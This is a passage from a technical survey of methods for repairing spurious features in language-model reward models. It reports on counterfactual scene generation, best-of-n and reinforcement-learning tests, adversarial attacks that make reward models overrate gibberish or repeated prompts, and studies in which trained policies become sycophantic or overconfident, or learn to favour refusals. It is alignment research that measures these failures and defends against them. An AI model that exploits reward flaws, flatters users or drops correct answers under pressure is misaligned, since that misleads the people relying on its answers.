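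Peng and colleagues also found that the robot needed fewer demonstrations for fine-tuning with the more accurate answers. They show the reduction as curves and don't give a single figure for it. Because a program supplied the demonstrations and the training runs simulated human feedback at the participants' rate of correct answers, the evidence that the method reduces the work for real users is indirect.

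Mistakes are also harmful. When the feature mattered, participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would learn to ignore something its owner cares about, and with 81 colours, one wrong answer can produce 80 misleading copies. It would make sense to ask again before augmenting the data.

The method repairs a policy rather than a reward. To repair a reward, a developer could label the demonstration and its copies as ties, but the study didn't test this.

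### Unrealistic situations

The most informative scene may be one that could never occur. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, measured this trade-off. Their algorithm generates a recording τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the recording would be as a question and p how likely it is under a model of the environment. With λ at zero, realism is no longer a direct requirement.

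The best setting depended on the task. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal without falling into a trap that it rarely came near during training. Unrealistic recordings were essential because they could place the robot in the trap. Agents trained on them never fell in, whereas those trained on real recordings failed 75% of the time. In a car-racing game, keeping the recordings physically possible worked best. An intermediate setting was best for recognizing handwritten digits.

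A formula supplied the answers in all three tasks. Real people would probably find strange scenes harder to judge, which is a reason to require more realism than these experiments suggest.

Restricting the search to plausible environments can also exclude useful ones. In CRED, someone decides in advance what the search may change. If the developer of the ball-fetching robot makes the positions adjustable but not the colours, the search will never produce a blue ball. A broader search can produce implausible scenes. When He and Dragan placed cars and cones at random, some scenes had other cars driving straight into the cones.

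### Questions people can't answer reliably

A person may be unsure which recording is better even when a scene separates two rewards perfectly. If the rewards differ in many weights, each recording will be better in some ways and worse in others. Mindermann and colleagues let designers adjust a few weights at a time partly for this reason.

Information gain favours clear choices only to the extent that its model of human error is accurate. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that errors depend only on the difference in reward, so it predicts the same error rate for two short, simple recordings as for two long, confusing ones with the same difference. Recordings that are optimal for some reward have a visible purpose, which may be why participants found CRED's questions easier than those with random movements.

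### One policy per candidate

Creating new situations reduces the number of questions people have to answer but requires more computation. If CRED tries 20 environments with ten rewards in each, it has to solve 200 optimization problems before asking one question. If each takes ten minutes of reinforcement learning, that is about 33 hours of computing per question. Tung and colleagues list this two-level search as a limitation of CRED. They trained policies only for the landing task and used faster planning methods for the other two.

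He and Dragan needed 32,000 plans per proposal (500 rewards in 64 environments). Computing these one at a time, at 2.57 plans per second, would take about three and a half hours. Their program computed them in parallel in batches of 500, at 158 plans per second, and a proposal took four minutes. This was possible because they could write the car's motion as simple equations. They consider reinforcement learning too slow for this step.

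In a fixed environment, one can calculate the behaviours in advance. Mindermann and colleagues did this for a pool of rewards, so no planning was needed while the designer answered. But a search over environments needs new behaviours for every environment it tries. The 2025 version of CRED suggests training one policy that adapts quickly to different rewards.

None of the studies above applied these methods to a language model. For a language model, a new prompt would serve as the new environment. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar when they generated opinionated questions to test for sycophancy. Training a chatbot for every candidate reward would take a lot of compute, but a developer could sample 64 answers to a new prompt once and find the one each reward scores highest. If two rewards favour different answers, the developer could then ask which of the two answers is better.

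### Costs

| Cost | CRED | Active Inverse Reward Design | Assisted Robust Reward Design | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | 6 per task with people, about 4 to 16 in simulation | 20 questions about rewards per experiment | None, but one new environment per round | One pair of runs per failure, plus copies of the demonstration |
| New human labels | One choice per question | One choice or a few weights per question, simulated | One revised reward per round | One demonstration and one judgement about the feature |
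| Model calls | None to a language model, but a simulator has to run every candidate | None to a language model | None to a language model, but 32,000 plans per round | None to a language model, but an image editor or simulator changes the scene |
| Extra training | One policy or plan per reward in every environment | Planning for a pool of rewards in advance | None beyond the planning | Fine-tuning on the copies |

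Creating new situations is most valuable when two features always coincide. When they nearly always coincide, it saves searching for the rare exceptions. It doesn't correct a bias shared by the people who answer. New situations can show people a feature that never occurred in training, such as lava, but their answers can teach the reward model about that feature only if the model's input includes it.

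## Testing whether the repair holds under optimization

After any of these repairs, a reward model may stop depending on length but start depending on something else, or it may overcorrect and penalize length. Held-out accuracy reveals neither error. A developer can run four further tests, in order of increasing cost, and go back to the data at the first failure:

1. Measure how the reward responds to the repaired feature on new counterfactual pairs from a different editor.
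2. Measure its accuracy on comparisons in which the spurious feature carries no information, then on a reversed-correlation test.
3. Let the reward model pick the best of n responses to each prompt, and examine its picks.
4. Train a policy on the reward, and judge the policy by a standard that doesn't depend on the reward model.

### New pairs from a different editor

A reward model trained on GPT-4o's edits may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of the feature. Testing it on pairs edited by another language model or by people shows whether the repair still works when the editor changes. The new editor should add the feature to some responses and remove it from others, so that the edited version isn't always the one with more of it. People also need to judge the pairs, because measuring skew and miscalibration requires comparing the reward model's choices with human ones.

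With 100 pairs, the measured skew is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a small remaining bias can go unnoticed. Two language models may also make the same unintended change, such as adding facts whenever they lengthen an answer. And the test covers only features that someone thought of editing, which can leave out many others. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an automated audit of a recent Skywork reward model in which 10 of 17 suspected attributes raised the reward although a language-model judge disfavored them. The 10 included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

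### Removing and reversing the correlation

Even a reward that penalizes the spurious feature passes a reversed-correlation test, as may have happened in the hotel task. The developer therefore also needs a test set in which the feature carries no information.

RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, uses a similar design for style (length and formatting). The better answer has the more attractive style in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs and the less attractive style in hard pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that the top-ranked reward model averaged 70.1% even though its score on hard pairs, 46.6%, was below chance. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 74.7% on normal ones.

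Both test sets only check which response scores higher, but a policy also depends on by how much. If training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀, with strength β, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Doubling every reward leaves all accuracies unchanged but has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further towards whatever the reward overrates. Repairs often change the spread of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends reporting the scores' standard deviation on a fixed set of responses before and after the repair.

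### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A more basic problem is that a fixed test set doesn't show what the policy will write. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated on such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from an overcorrection or a shift to another spurious feature, even when the true reward of every response in the set is known.

A simplified version of the proof's example shows why. Suppose the reward is c₁ × length + c₂ × confidence, and these two features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's responses. Training on this reward moves the average confidence by (Σ₁₂c₁ + Σ₂₂c₂)/β, where Σ₂₂ is the variance of confidence and Σ₁₂ is its covariance with length. Removing the length term therefore changes the trained policy's average confidence by

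−Σ₁₂c₁/β.

If the policy's longer answers are less confident, perhaps because hedging takes words, Σ₁₂ is negative and confidence rises even though its weight hasn't changed. If length and confidence are unrelated in the policy's answers, confidence stays the same. The test set, the reward and the repair can be identical in both cases, so detecting the difference requires examining the policy's own answers.

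### Best-of-n selection

The least compute-intensive way to examine such answers is to sample many per prompt and see which ones the reward model scores highest. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses this method to retest two published corrections for length. One fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The other finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones, and removes it.

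The researchers applied both corrections to one older reward model and four recent ones, using 64 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the curve correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That measure pools responses to different prompts, but best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt. The table therefore shows the average correlation within prompts, and how often the corrected model's top-scoring response beat the original model's after an adjustment for length.

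| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve correction | After activation correction | Wins, curve | Wins, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
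| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After the curve correction, the correlation between answer length and score within prompts was stronger than before on three of the four recent models, but shorter answers now scored higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation became stronger on all four models, and longer answers scored higher.

Removing the overall relation between reward and length can still leave a length bias within each prompt, because length varies both between prompts and within them. Suppose the slope of reward against length is 0.5 between prompts and 0.1 within a prompt, and length varies equally in both ways. The overall slope is then 0.3. Subtracting this trend brings the overall slope to zero but changes the slope within a prompt to −0.2, which is twice as steep as before and in the opposite direction.

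The damage was modest. After the curve correction, the win rates were all within 2 points of 50%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell noticeably with only one reward model, from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation correction did better on four models and worse on the fifth, so neither was safe to use on a reward model without testing it on that model first.

Best-of-n selection can miss errors because it only chooses among answers the starting policy already produces. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 0.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 64. Reinforcement learning can make such a behaviour common, as it did with the spinning arm in Reacher.

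### Training a policy

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) also reports a repair that worked as intended on length but failed elsewhere. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
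|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, free-form answers (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

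The strongest penalty made answers about a sixth shorter. The policy also got many more factual questions wrong, stated slightly more confidence, and became worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. The researchers use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases like this, where a repair aimed at one spurious feature makes the policy exploit another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging and cite evidence that reward models score confident wording higher. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

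The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, so the strong penalty may have harmed the policy in some way unrelated to confidence. Results also varied widely across seeds, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52%. But accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change.

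A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called this repair a success. The independent standard therefore has to cover features nobody tried to repair. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two starting policies from different model families. A language model used as a judge shouldn't get the same instructions that shaped the reward, or it may accept the same errors. Even then, this test can miss features outside the chosen list and errors that only appear with longer training.

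### What this implies for added pairs

These failures followed a penalty and corrections to finished reward models. The experiments didn't add or change any comparisons, so they don't show that counterfactual pairs or ties cause substitution. *Reward Bias Substitution* predicts but doesn't prove that its result about fixed test sets extends to changes in the data. Comparing the policies before and after a repair works for any kind of repair.

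Added pairs could also cause substitution in a way that a penalty can't. A penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, but retraining changes all its parameters, so removing the weight on length can raise the weight on lists or confident wording. This can happen even with ties that differ in only one feature.

Some of the 30 repairs the paper surveys changed the data. One study balanced the comparisons by length, and its reward model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. When another team repeated the method, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of cases and the ordinary one in 45%. A third study reweighted Skywork's comparisons, and accuracy on one group of safety comparisons fell by 44 points. The new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal, so the reward model may have learned to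 favour refusals.

RRM, Crome and the pairs that Kim and colleagues wrote did better, since policies trained on those rewards improved on benchmarks. However, none of those studies tracked changes in the policies' responses beyond length and, for Crome, refusals of harmless requests, so the policies may have become more confident or flattering without anyone noticing. None of the 30 works reported enough to rule out substitution.

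### Adversarial training: searching for the next error

If a policy reveals a new error, its answers are natural material for the next pairs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this search with a method called Adv-RM. A language model, the adversary, learns to write responses that one reward model overrates:

1. Train two reward models, R₁ and R₂, for example on the same comparisons in different random orders, and put their scores on the same scale.
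2. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning. If R₁ scores its response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the adversary earns R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise it earns R₁ − C, with C large enough that this is always worse.
3. Keep the responses that pass this threshold and for which R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the winner.
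5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat.

The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ matters much more than a high one from R₁. With equal weights, the adversary can succeed with a good response that R₁ scores higher than R₂ does. In a simulation where a third reward model defined true quality, the unequal weights raised the rate of successful attacks from 16% to 93%.

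The labels need no human judgement, but using them assumes that strong disagreement means a bad response. This seems reasonable only for extreme cases, since the correlation between disagreement and true quality in the simulation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversary's. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and had four people judge 50 pairs for each method. The attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, where success meant that people judged the response with the higher reward to be worse. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation.

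Two rounds were enough to make the attack fail, and further rounds brought little benefit. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the adversary's responses resemble one another. On real preference data, policies trained on the new reward kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward. In the simulation, the new reward raised the policies' best performance only slightly, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later. The average RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. RRM was a strong competitor, and developers could combine the two methods.

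Retraining from scratch may be important. Tien and colleagues continued to train the same reward model on its policy's mistakes, and the error remained.

Adv-RM, like choosing questions by information gain, misses errors that the reward models share. If both models overrate flattery, their scores don't disagree, so the adversary gets no reward for flattering. A failed attack therefore shows that this adversary can't find more errors, but shared errors may remain.

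### Sycophancy from comparisons that contain none

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe an error that apparently did not come from particular examples in the data, so searching for bad examples may not find it. They asked OLMo 3, an open language model with published training data, 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with phrases such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before preference training with DPO and 31.6% of the time after it.

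Almost half of the comparisons used delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing response. On the same test, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 38.1% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped winners and losers, the rate fell to 0.6%, but accuracy on the full set of questions dropped from 56% to 39%, so swapping is not a usable repair.

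The comparisons themselves look harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 favors giving in to the user. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of winning responses and 6.4% of losing ones agreed with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response won 10.6% of the time.

To see where the behaviour came from, the researchers trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The ratio seems to matter more than the level. OLMo 2 7B gave in 46.4% of the time and OLMo 2 32B 27.1%, but a student trained with the 7B model's responses as preferred and the 32B model's as rejected gave in only 17.9% of the time.

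The teachers' sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet students trained to prefer the 14B model's responses gave in 24.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for students trained on the reversed labels. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models may also make students give in.

The researchers ranked individual comparisons by how closely they matched the change in the model's activations during DPO, but deleting up to 60,000 of them did not reduce the rate. The same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after 30,000 deletions. A random sample of 75,000 delta-learning pairs was enough to produce a rate of 31.1%.

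A developer therefore can't count on finding and editing the examples responsible. Adding new pairs could still help, because it doesn't require locating the cause. For example, the winning response could keep a correct answer after the user objects, while the losing one abandons it. Blank and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or letting a judge choose winners from many models. OLMo 3's comparisons of the second kind, used alone, raised the sycophancy rate to only 21.1%.

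The result also matters for writing counterfactual pairs. If one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, training on the pairs may teach differences between the two models that no reader would notice in any single pair. Having the same model rewrite both responses reduces this risk. The evidence comes from student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and covers one kind of sycophancy. The methods tested train the policy directly on comparisons, so a separate reward model might behave differently.

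### Use by developers

Blank and colleagues also report that the comparisons for OLMo 3, an open model, came from 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. They report that Tülu 3, another open model, also used a GPT judge to choose among responses from many models. Neither description mentions counterfactual pairs or ties. Delta-learning pairs are almost the opposite of counterfactual pairs, because the two responses differ in everything that distinguishes a large model from a small one.

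Bukharin and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, attacked two of the company's reward models but report retraining only smaller, experimental ones. These accounts do not establish whether other companies use counterfactual pairs or ties in deployed models.

### Costs

| Cost | The four tests | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | At least 100 pairs per feature, for testing only | About 1,000 added to the training data |
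| New human labels | Several judgements per test pair | None for training |
| Model calls | Rewrites for the test pairs, plus up to 64 responses per prompt | None to an outside model, but the adversary writes responses throughout its training |
| Extra training | One policy per seed and starting policy | 672 GPU hours for two rounds, compared with 224 for ordinary training |

Adversarial training helps most when features nearly always coincide, because it produces responses that the original data lacked. It can also help when they always coincide, provided the two reward models rely on different features. It doesn't correct a label bias that both models have learned, and it can't supply a causal feature missing from the input.
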